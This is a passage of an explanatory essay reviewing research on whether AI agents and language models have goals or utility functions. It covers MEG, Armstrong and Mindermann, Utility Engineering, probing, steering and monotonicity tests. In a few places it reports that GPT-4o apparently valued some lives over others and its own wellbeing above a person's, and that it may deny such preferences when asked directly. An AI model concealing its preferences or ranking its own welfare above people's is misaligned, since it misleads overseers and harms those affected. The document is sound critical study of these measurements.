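The mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, so no preference about cheese predicts its moves better than guessing. But suppose utility may also depend on the move and on where the cheese was at the time. We can then assign 1 to whatever the mouse does in each situation and 0 to the alternative. As β grows, the model's predictions of every move approach certainty, and the mouse's score approaches the maximum.

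The same assignment works for any deterministic policy (one that always gives the same action in the same situation), however many actions there are. It is a one-step version of Shah's utility functions over histories. The measure no longer distinguishes a mouse that pursues something from one that doesn't. The tautology now comes from the choice of what the mouse might be maximising, rather than from the claim that it maximises something.

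MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and say that any measure of goal-directedness needs a way to avoid it. They do this by excluding the agent's own actions from the things its utility may depend on. They conclude that measuring how far a language model is directed towards the text it writes would not be very insightful, since the text is its actions. But a measure that leaves things out can miss a goal. If the mouse is looking for water and we measure only cheese, its score may be misleadingly low, so a low score does not show that an agent has no goal.

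As an alternative, they mention penalising complicated utility functions, which would be closer to Dennett's standard. "It wants the cheese" is much shorter than a list of the mouse's moves, but a utility function that rewards each move is not.

A penalty would not exclude the mouse that always goes left, because "it likes going left" is short too. But "it goes left" is shorter still and predicts the same moves. As with the thermostat, a goal has to predict better than a simple habit, not just better than chance. MEG compares the goal only with chance, so if the cheese were always on the left, the mouse that always goes left would score 0.69 for pursuing cheese.

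Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, deal with goals tailored to fit an agent's behaviour in another way. They take the probability of getting the agent's policy by drawing a reward function at random and then picking a near-optimal policy for it. They divide this by the probability of getting the same policy by picking one at random. A policy that suits only one peculiar reward function gets a low score, because we would rarely draw that function.

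Suppose an agent can stay where it is or go through a door and enter one of three rooms, and its reward depends only on where it ends up. A policy specifies whether to use the door and which room to enter beyond it, so there are six policies, each with probability ⅙ if we pick one at random. If we draw the rewards at random instead, each of the four places is the best one with probability ¼. "Use the door and enter room A" is therefore optimal with probability ¼ and scores ¼ ÷ ⅙ = 1.5. When staying is best, the optimal policy still specifies the best of the three rooms, so "stay, but enter room A if ever beyond the door" is optimal with probability ¼ × ⅓ = ¹⁄₁₂ and scores 0.5.

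An agent that stays because it likes the place also gets the low score. The ratio is therefore better at detecting behaviour that many goals would favour than at detecting a particular goal. In Xu and Rivera's tests on 10,000 small random environments, whether a policy stayed put was the best clue to whether it had come from a reward function.

Xu and Rivera also tested Meta's language model Llama 2. They trained some copies on every word or word fragment in the solutions to mathematics problems, and others on only one per solution, picked at random. A classifier that examined the models' internal activity could tell the two kinds apart, even when it had been trained on a different set of problems. Xu and Rivera assume, by analogy with the small environments, that the trace left by the sparser training is a sign of goal-directedness.

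Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticise both measures in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They point out that a mouse running towards cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and that these goals may predict the same run. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective property, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

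Their premise is right, as the agents that headed for the nearest goal squares illustrate. But how well a model fits a mouse is objective. Once we have chosen cheese as the outcome, our preferences don't affect whether the mouse scores 0.37 or 0. We can also distinguish two goals wherever they predict different behaviour, for example by offering cheese to a well-fed mouse. No experiment will distinguish every goal from every other, but an observer seldom needs one that does.

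### Opposite wishes behind the same behaviour

A harder problem is that an agent's behaviour depends on both what it wants and how well it plans, and we can't observe either separately, even if we know exactly what the agent will do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* how little we can learn about either from behaviour alone.

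One way to study how an AI system might learn what people want by watching them is to describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function specifies what she wants. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. The description fits if the planner, given the reward function, produces what she does.

Suppose an agent always goes left. At least three accounts fit.

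- It likes going left, and plans rationally.
- It dislikes going left, and plans anti-rationally, always choosing what it likes least.
- It has no preferences, and goes left out of habit.

In fact, any reward function fits any behaviour, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores it.

The accounts make identical predictions, so someone who only wants to know where the agent will go can use any of them, but the choice matters to someone who wants to help it. On the first account we should clear the path to the left, on the second we should block it, and on the third it makes no difference. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that if an assistant makes no assumptions about how a person plans, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the assistant's loss at least half of the worst possible.

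The opposite accounts can both be plausible. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out that he is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he has them. Her call fits both accounts, although she has opposite wishes in them.

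Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing accounts by their simplicity favours the wrong ones. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

No account that fits a person's policy can be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy, because applying the account's planner to its reward function produces the policy, and that step takes only a short instruction. But adding a few lines to the program turns it into an account. "Whatever the reward, follow this policy" gives an account on which she has only habits. "Give a reward of 1 for following this policy and 0 otherwise, and choose the highest reward" describes her as perfectly rational. Adding two minus signs to that second account describes her as perfectly anti-rational. All three are nearly as short as any account that fits her policy can be.

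An account we would find reasonable is probably longer, since it has to say which of her actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account would have to include such details. Even then, reversing the signs of both its planner and its reward function would give an account that fits her actions equally well and is barely longer.

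Two steps in this argument are less secure than the rest. First, the number of lines we have to add depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that reasonable accounts are longer. Second, they require an account to reproduce the policy exactly. Dennett would accept some errors for a shorter account, so "it wants cheese and gets it nine times in ten" could be a better account of the mouse than a complete program. Allowing errors answers part of the objection, but not the reversal of signs, because an approximate account has an opposite that is just as short.

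MEG has the same ambiguity. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for a utility function that rewards getting the cheese, because the model can use a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues note that an agent that minimises a utility function can score as high as one that maximises it. They suggest that agents that do worse than chance could get a negative score.

With that change, the mouse would score −0.69 for wanting cheese. The score shows that the position of the cheese governs what the mouse does. To read it as a dislike of cheese, we also have to assume that the mouse tries to get what it likes, rather than planning anti-rationally.

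### Telling a goal from a planning error

People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about planning that they did not learn from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. In the comments on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, one reader described using a kitchen knife to make a sandwich. The anti-rational account implies that he wanted to stab himself. The reader thought that plain cases like this would eliminate most of the harmful accounts. Armstrong agreed that they eliminate the crudest ones, but thought that many mistaken accounts would remain and that nobody had stated the necessary assumptions in enough detail.

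The most common assumption, which MEG makes when β is positive, is that agents make random mistakes and make worse ones less often. This works badly when mistakes are systematic. If someone means to see a dentist but puts it off every week, a model that allows only random mistakes will imply that she prefers not to go. Some models estimate preferences and errors together, but their users must still decide what kinds of error to allow.

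Another approach is to measure planning ability separately. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who first test what a language model can do in controlled tasks. They then estimate the best performance it could achieve with those abilities and measure how close it comes. This way, a model that can't do the task isn't mistaken for one that lacks the goal, but this works only if the model was trying in the first set of tests.

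Varying the environment can help tell apart other explanations of an agent's behaviour. For example, moving the cheese from side to side distinguishes a mouse that pursues cheese from one that always goes left. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh proved in 2016 that an observer who can design the environments can identify an agent's reward function, apart from its scale and zero point, if the agent always acts optimally. The proof doesn't extend to agents that may plan badly, because an anti-rational agent, which minimises its reward, would behave identically to an optimal agent with the opposite reward function in every environment.

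In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on a grid, and varied the grid. Rotating or reflecting it made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was pursuing the goal rather than habitually moving in one direction. But when they offered two equally short routes and put a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. The goal of reaching the square does not predict this preference. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress from texts about games.

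Interventions go further and change how actions lead to outcomes. Suppose a moving floor carries the mouse in the opposite direction to the one it runs in. A mouse that wants the cheese should learn to run away from it, while a mouse that runs towards the smell out of habit will keep missing it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues defined agents in 2023 as systems that adapt to such changes. MacDermott and colleagues think these changes might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, which predict behaviour only under the conditions in which we first observed it. But a mouse that wants the cheese and hasn't understood the floor will also miss it, so failing to adapt may reflect a false belief rather than a missing goal.

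Evidence from inside the system can help to tell these apart. If Alice were a computer program, we could inspect her code to see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this might reveal her wishes, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance.

Armstrong's essay is more sceptical. It describes an agent that presses one button and changes to another whenever an outsider presses a switch. We know the agent's complete program, but the switch could still be overriding its wishes, freeing it to follow them, or changing them.

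Arghal and colleagues looked for a representation of the grid inside GPT-OSS-20B. They trained small networks, called probes, to predict what was in each square from the model's internal activity, and compared the predictions with the real grid. About 70 to 75 per cent of the predictions were correct. The probes located the model and the goal roughly, but often got the walls wrong.

The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. This suggests that the model often went wrong because it misjudged the grid, not because it had stopped pursuing the goal. Some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four moves and often more than one is optimal. Overall, the real grid still predicted the model's moves better, with about 87 per cent of them optimal on the real grid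 and 82.5 per cent on the decoded map.

Probes also have to be specific to the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. Different networks can evidently pursue the same goal with different weights, so a probe that works on one model may not work on another.

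Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the decoded map guides the model's moves, by replacing the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, did not affect the moves. Replacing it in every layer at once did affect them, but only at positions that held the text of the grid or came immediately before the model's answer. The probes may therefore have found information that the model contains but does not use to choose its moves.

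## The claim that language models have utility functions

Arghal and colleagues had to infer a goal from moves on a grid. But a language model can also answer questions, so researchers can ask it to choose between a kayak and a horse, or between a carbon tax and a fall in world poverty. They can then look for a utility function that fits its answers.

Economists first tested language models on budget choices. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 100 points to divide between two goods at 25 different sets of prices, and checked its choices against GARP. They did this with four pairs of goods: two risky assets, money now and money later, money for itself and money for someone else, and meat and tomatoes. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that the average score on Afriat's index was above 0.997 in all four cases,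 higher than people achieve in comparable experiments. The scores fell significantly when Chen and colleagues stated prices as points per unit rather than units per point, although the budgets were the same. They also fell when the model had to pick from eleven ready-made bundles. Andrews adds that the test is fairly narrow because it used only two goods at a time and a limited number of budgets.

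In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked about a far wider range of things. They concluded that language models have coherent value systems, and that these become more coherent as models get larger.

### Fitting utilities to 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". They showed pairs of these to 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, asked which the model would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". This is a forced choice, because the model cannot abstain or call the options equal. They presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times, since a model's answer can vary between runs. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they tested only some of them, concentrating on outcomes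 that seemed close in value or that they had rarely compared.

A model might choose the kayak over the horse eight times in ten. To represent this, they used a Thurstonian model, in which each outcome's utility is not a fixed number but a random draw from a bell curve. The curve for outcome *o* has a mean μ(o), which is how much the language model values the outcome on average, and a variance σ²(o), which is how much that value fluctuates between comparisons. The probability of choosing x over y is

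P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1, falls below z. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1, the horse has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of ½. The formula gives Φ(1), so the language model should choose the kayak 84 per cent of the time. If each variance were 2, it would give Φ(½), or 69 per cent.

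Not every set of answers fits this formula. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the options beforehand, and the kayak, for example, has the same mean and variance in every pair. So they had 1,000 numbers to fit the probabilities for many thousands of pairs.

### Cycles and held-out choices

In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Random strict preferences would form a cycle 25 per cent of the time, because each of the three pairs can go either way, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns, and two of these are cycles, one in each direction. The models' rate could have been close to 25 per cent, so a rate below 1 per cent is a real finding.

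We can work out roughly how consistent a model has to be to achieve this. Suppose it has a ranking and follows it with probability p on each pair, independently. The probability of a cycle is then p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p). This is 9 per cent at p = 0.9 and falls below 1 per cent only when p reaches about 0.99. A real model can be less consistent and still achieve the same result, because its mistakes will mostly involve outcomes it values almost equally. Many of the comparisons are also easy when the list includes both an asteroid impact and a gift of $500,000.

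However, as with GARP, ruling out random choice doesn't show what a ranking is based on. A program that always chose the longer description would never produce a cycle either, as long as no two were the same length.

Newer models also do well on this kind of test. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. When a model preferred the first of three portfolios to the second and the second to the third, they checked whether it also preferred the first to the third. Four models always did, and the lowest score was 86 per cent, for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

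Predicting held-out choices is a stricter test of coherence than counting preference cycles. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to some of a model's choices and used them to predict others. The predictions would have failed for a model that chose at random, or for one whose liking for an option depended on the alternative. They were less accurate for smaller models, so the test can detect a lack of coherence. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions, added spelling mistakes or relabelled the options.

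### Lotteries, and steps towards a goal

Mazeika and colleagues also included lotteries among the options, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were any other outcome, then compared it with the average utility of its prizes. The difference was smaller in more capable models.

This prediction could have failed. On von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale, a lottery's utility equals the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities by construction. But the gaps on a Thurstonian scale come from how reliably a model chooses one outcome over another, so the fitting procedure doesn't force a lottery's utility to equal that average. If $100 has a utility of 2 and nothing has a utility of 0, an even chance of either could have come out at 1.6 rather than 1.

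A model might satisfy the axioms of expected utility by doing arithmetic. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that models satisfy these axioms more often when they reason before answering. One of them, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3, switched from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average winnings exceeded the sure sum. It could have learned from a textbook to choose the option with the higher average.

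Mazeika and colleagues therefore also tested outcomes whose probabilities the model had to estimate. The utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should be close to the average of the utilities for individual Democrats winning, weighted by their chances. The difference between the two was again smaller in more capable models. Simple arithmetic is less likely to explain this result, though a model might give these outcomes similar values only because people write about them in similar ways.

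Another experiment tested whether models value some things as a means to others. Each of its 20 scenarios had two starting points and two endings. In a scenario where the endings are worth 1 and 0, a starting point that leads to the good ending 70 per cent of the time should be worth 0.7, and one that leads to it 20 per cent of the time should be worth 0.2. Larger models came closer to this pattern. The fit became much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, which shows that the method doesn't produce a good fit with just any probabilities.

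### Answers in the model's own words

Utilities that only described which letter a model picks would be of little interest, so Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. In the largest models, the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

This result is more impressive the more options there were, since a random guess would be right half the time with two paintings and a tenth of the time with ten. The test could have come out negative, and for smaller models it largely did. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave its top-ranked option only 36.6 per cent of the time.

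The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer as a simulated assembly of American citizens would. Its forced choices agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6 per cent of new questions, up from 73.2 per cent. Its open answers matched its top-ranked option 30.0 per cent of the time, which the researchers read as a sign that the model still used its utilities after training. But for a model of this size, the utilities did not predict most of the open answers either before or after training.

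Even a perfect match would only show that two kinds of answer agree. The model's behaviour in a task may differ from both, since a model that says it would save a particular painting might not save it.

### Exchange rates between lives

The paper became widely known for its finding that GPT-4o values some people's lives more than others'. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that the model would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They noted that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

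To obtain these rates, they fitted utilities to different quantities of each good, such as the lives of N people from a given country, and drew a curve through them:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

They then found what quantities of two goods have the same utility. Suppose the curves for American and Japanese lives both have a = 0.5, and b is 1.15 higher for Japanese lives. One Japanese life is worth N American lives when 0.5 ln N = 1.15, so N ≈ 10. If the difference in b were 0.8, N would be about 5. Because of the logarithm, a modest error in the utilities can double or halve the exchange rate.

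The researchers left out any good whose utilities were too far from the curve, so a poor fit could rule out an exchange rate. Anyone can check the predictions that follow from the remaining rates. For example, GPT-4o should choose one Japanese life over five American ones. It might not, and it might call the lives equal if allowed to.

### When the answer follows the letter

Sometimes a model answers "A" whichever option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues found that this became rarer as models grew, but that GPT-4o still tended towards "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B", when they had no firm preference. Averaging the two orders gives each option 50 per cent, which the Thurstonian model treats as a tie. Mazeika and colleagues argue in an appendix that this is correct, because models have learned to express indifference by always picking the same letter when they have to choose.

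Their best evidence is a series of choices between money and a car. GPT-4o consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. When the sum was $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. So the letter decided the answer only when the two options were fairly close in value.

They also point out that averaging the orders makes the utilities much better at predicting held-out choices. This is weaker evidence, because averaging would improve the predictions even if the preference for a letter were just a bias that had nothing to do with expressing indifference. Similarly, if you weigh a parcel in each pan of a faulty balance and average the results, you get a better estimate of its weight whatever is wrong with the balance.

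Even if the model has no preference between $3,000 and the car, it may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap rather than being indifferent. If it kept answering "A" at $2,500, $3,000 and $3,500, it would be better described as having a gap, or a preference too weak to overcome its habit of answering "A". The averaging records a tie in all these cases, so the method partly assumes completeness rather than testing it.

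Buchanan and Foster provide some support for the appendix. They showed seven open models each pair of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14 per cent of pairs in which the higher return came with more risk, and in 42 per cent of pairs in which both portfolios had equal utility under the function fitted to that model. Position therefore matters more when the options are closer in value. This would be expected if models used position to express indifference, but also if they had a slight position bias that a strong preference could override.

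Other evidence is harder to reconcile with the appendix. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas with no agreed answer. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash had little room to reason, it favoured the same letter on all 18, whichever order the options came in. It scored 0.06 on an index from 0 (evenly split choices) to 1 (always taking the same side), so it looked almost neutral. When it could reason, it favoured the same letter in both orders on only 22 per cent of the dilemmas and scored 0.63.

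In the first setting, DeepSeek seems more likely to have been failing to respond to the content of the dilemmas than expressing indifference. If sticking to a letter expressed indifference, the model would have been indifferent about every dilemma in that setting and held firm views on many of them in the other. Won and colleagues do not regard the second set of answers as the model's true values either. Reasoning does not always reduce position bias. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their thinking before choosing, the bias grew in three of them and changed direction in the fourth.

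Averaging can also produce a ranking that a model doesn't follow in either order. The figures in this table are invented.

| Preference | First order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| y over z | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| x over z | 30% | 90% | 60% |

In the first order, the model usually prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, which is a cycle. In the reversed order, each of these preferences is usually reversed, so the cycle runs the other way. Yet the averages rank x above y and y above z, with no cycle.

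Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found something similar in real models. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using six groups of scenarios, each in both orders. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistencies, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario group. Only 36 of the 60 sets of choices fitted a single ranking even loosely. When they averaged each model's choices across its twelve sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, but for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok this ranking matched none of the separate sets.

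Wasson and colleagues averaged over different scenarios as well as different orders, whereas Mazeika and colleagues compared the same 500 descriptions throughout, so the problem is probably smaller in their data. They could check by counting cycles separately for each order. If the rate stayed near 1 per cent, averaging could not explain it.

### A ranking learned from text

Even if the fitted utilities survive all these objections, they might describe only a ranking that the models learned from text. People write about falling poverty as good news and asteroid impacts as disasters, and a model trained to predict their writing could learn this ranking the same way it learns the capitals of countries. It could report the ranking consistently without having any tendency to act on it.

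This explanation fits the paper's finding that the utilities of different models became more alike as the models grew. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlap in the models' training data is the cause. They do not think this makes the utilities less important, since a model might act on its values wherever it learned them. But forced choices between descriptions cannot test whether a model acts on them.

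Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which calculate a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, to predict the utility of each outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. The probes could have failed, but their success does not show that the model has anything more than a learned ranking. A model that can report a ranking must compute it somewhere, and a probe may only detect that an outcome sounds pleasant. It may also pick up information that the model doesn't use, as with the map that Arghal and colleagues decoded. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a stronger test called steering, in which researchers alter the model's internal activity and check whether its choices change.

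Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used both probes and steering. They asked Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B to choose which of two tasks to carry out, fitted utilities to the choices, and trained a linear probe to predict those utilities. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The probe also did better than one trained on a separate program's representation of the tasks' content, so that content, as the program represents it, doesn't account for all of the probe's success.

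They then changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. By default, Gemma's probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. When they told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe scored harmful tasks 1.15 points higher. The probe based only on the text still scored harmful tasks lower. If Gemma's probe had detected only how nice a task sounds, its scores should not have reversed either.

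For the steering test, they added the pattern the probe had found to Gemma's activity while it read about one task, and subtracted it while Gemma read about the other. At one extreme, Gemma chose the first task about 99 per cent of the time, and about 1 per cent when they reversed the signs. A random pattern of the same strength had no effect. This is evidence, which a list of answers could not provide, that the pattern can influence choices.

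It is less clear that the pattern represents only preference. Strengthening it also made Gemma comply with up to 65 per cent of harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, so the pattern may represent something broader, such as willingness. Gilg and colleagues allow that it may partly reflect how much a task stands out, and they also found other patterns that predicted preferences.

The same pattern also helped predict the utilities of other characters that Gemma played. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with those of the default assistant, yet the probe trained on the assistant predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. Steering with the assistant's pattern also changed the choices of every character tested. The characters therefore seem to have different preferences but share some of the mechanism that produces them.

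The results for Qwen were weaker, and steering had no comparable effect on its choices. A probe for the default assistant predicted almost nothing about a version of Qwen trained to be sadistic, and the reverse was also true. Anyone who attributes a utility function to one of these models therefore needs to specify which character they mean.

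## Whether fitted utilities survive a change in the question

If GPT-4o really values one Japanese life as much as ten American ones, it should show that preference whether it answers with a letter or on a scale. Checking whether the fitted utilities still hold when a researcher changes the wording, the possible answers or the other options on offer is a real test, because they might not.

### When a model may call the options equal

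In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of 11 countries by answering on a scale instead of choosing "A" or "B". One scale had four points, so the model had to lean towards one country. The other had a fifth point in the middle for no preference.

GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found, but gave every country the midpoint on the five-point scale. Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings and did not fit exchange rates, so they reproduced the finding that GPT-4o ranks the countries but did not check the exchange rates between them.

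The two results are compatible if the model is indifferent to nationality and breaks ties consistently, as someone who likes two restaurants equally may always pick the one on the left. But an indifferent model would save five American lives rather than one Japanese life, whereas a model that valued one Japanese life as much as ten American lives would save the Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues did vary the number of lives, which is some evidence against tie-breaking, but they never offered a neutral answer. An experimenter could settle the matter by varying the numbers and offering a neutral answer in the same experiment. GPT-4o may also have learned that people find it offensive to rank lives by nationality, in which case it might pick the midpoint whatever its other choices imply.

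In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models give neutral answers. They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways for each model. First they asked the model to compare the values in the abstract. Then they described 3,000 dilemmas to it and recorded which values its chosen actions favoured. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

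When the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions, they chose one of these options between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. Mahajan and colleagues discarded these answers and ranked the values using the remaining ones. The new rankings usually agreed better with the forced choices in the dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Forcing an answer to the abstract questions had evidently mixed firm preferences with arbitrary ones, and the firm ones carried over to a different kind of question.

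When the models could give neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. This doesn't show that their preferences had reversed, because if a model answers "Depends" to nine dilemmas in ten, its ranking relies on the remaining tenth, which may be unrepresentative. But the neutral answers do count against completeness. "Depends" is a sensible answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, but it is harder to defend once a dilemma has supplied the details. For many of these models, the researchers got a full ranking of the 16 values only by requiring the models to choose.

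### Improving an option by degrees

Another way to change the question is to make one option better. Suppose a model prefers A to B, and A+ is the same as A but with more of what makes A desirable. The model should then prefer A+ to B. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this using outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list.

They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each outcome, making a "ladder" of seven tiers. A ladder might run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. They kept the 100 ladders whose order another model, GPT-5.5, could reliably recover. They then compared every tier with the same 30 statements, asking about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. This came to about 420,000 questions for each of 16 configurations, which included several models with reasoning switched on and off.

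Each pair of a ladder and a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, which show how often the model chose each tier over the statement. The figures in this table are invented.

| Tier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Ever falls? | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First curve | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1 | No | 0.88 |
| Second curve | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1 | Yes | 0.88 |

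Strict monotonicity is the share of curves that never fall. The first curve meets this condition, but the second falls at tier 5, which the model chose less often than tier 4.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a predictor distinguishes trials in which the model chose the ladder's outcome from trials in which it chose the statement. It is the chance that a random trial of the first kind gets a higher score than a random trial of the second kind, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Predicting from the tier alone gives an AUC of 0.88 for both curves in the table, so one small dip hardly affects AUC.

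Ajayi and colleagues fitted a rule to 80 per cent of the pairs for each ladder and tested it on the rest:

log-odds of choosing tier t over statement c = α + β(t − 4) + γ_c.

Here γ_c accounts for how easy statement c is to beat, and β is the amount each step up the ladder adds. The rule is in effect a simple utility function in which every step is worth the same amount.

The average AUC on held-out pairs was 91.8 per cent. Shuffling the tier labels lowered it to 66.4 per cent, which is still above 50 because some statements are easier to beat than others. But strict monotonicity averaged only 59.5 per cent and ranged from 10.1 to 80.1. The lowest figure came from a version of GLM-4.5 that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Excluding that version, the average is 62.8 and the range starts at 25.3.

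When the models compared two tiers of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher (better) one 97.3 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99.0 per cent of the time, but only 41.3 per cent of its curves never fell.

A high monotonicity score can also be misleading. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome in ten of 20 trials at every tier. Its curves would all be flat, and it would score 100 per cent. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1 per cent, but only 58.0 per cent of its curves showed a statistically significant rise, the smallest share of any configuration. Some of its comparisons may have been so one-sided that improving the outcome made no difference.

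| Model | Strict monotonicity without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by at least 17 points, but made little difference to two other models and lowered the score of GLM-4.5. Larger models did not consistently score higher. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 in both settings, although Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence grows with scale. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output, may make the small model more coherent, but this is a guess based on one family of models.

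### Whether the dips are noise

A fall of 0.05 in a win rate is one answer out of 20. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of choosing tier 4 over some statement and a 55 per cent chance of choosing tier 5. If its answers are independent, tier 5 will win fewer trials than tier 4 about 32 per cent of the time. A curve has six such steps, so a chooser with orderly but noisy preferences could often fail.

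Ajayi and colleagues reply that the curves have a clear trend. The closest curve that moves in only one direction fits the win rates well, with an average R² of 0.932 (1 would be a perfect fit), and 77.2 per cent of curves rise significantly. But a chooser with orderly preferences and some noise in its choices would produce the same trend. Showing that the dips are real would require counting those too large to be due to chance. Their appendix defines two such checks but gives no results for them.

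They have a better reply, which is that they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. A model then gives its most probable answer nearly every time, so chance should cause few dips. However, this setting also exaggerates slight leanings. Suppose that when tier 5 comes first, a model is 51 per cent likely to choose it and 49 per cent likely to choose tier 6. A small shift in that leaning may switch all ten answers in that order at once, which lowers the win rate by 0.5.

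Ajayi and colleagues also argue that noise would affect all subjects equally, whereas the models did much worse on personal freedom and religion than on life and species. This argument is unconvincing because noise causes more dips wherever the options are close in value. The comparison also relies on very few ladders: three for personal freedom, four for life and species, and one for religion.

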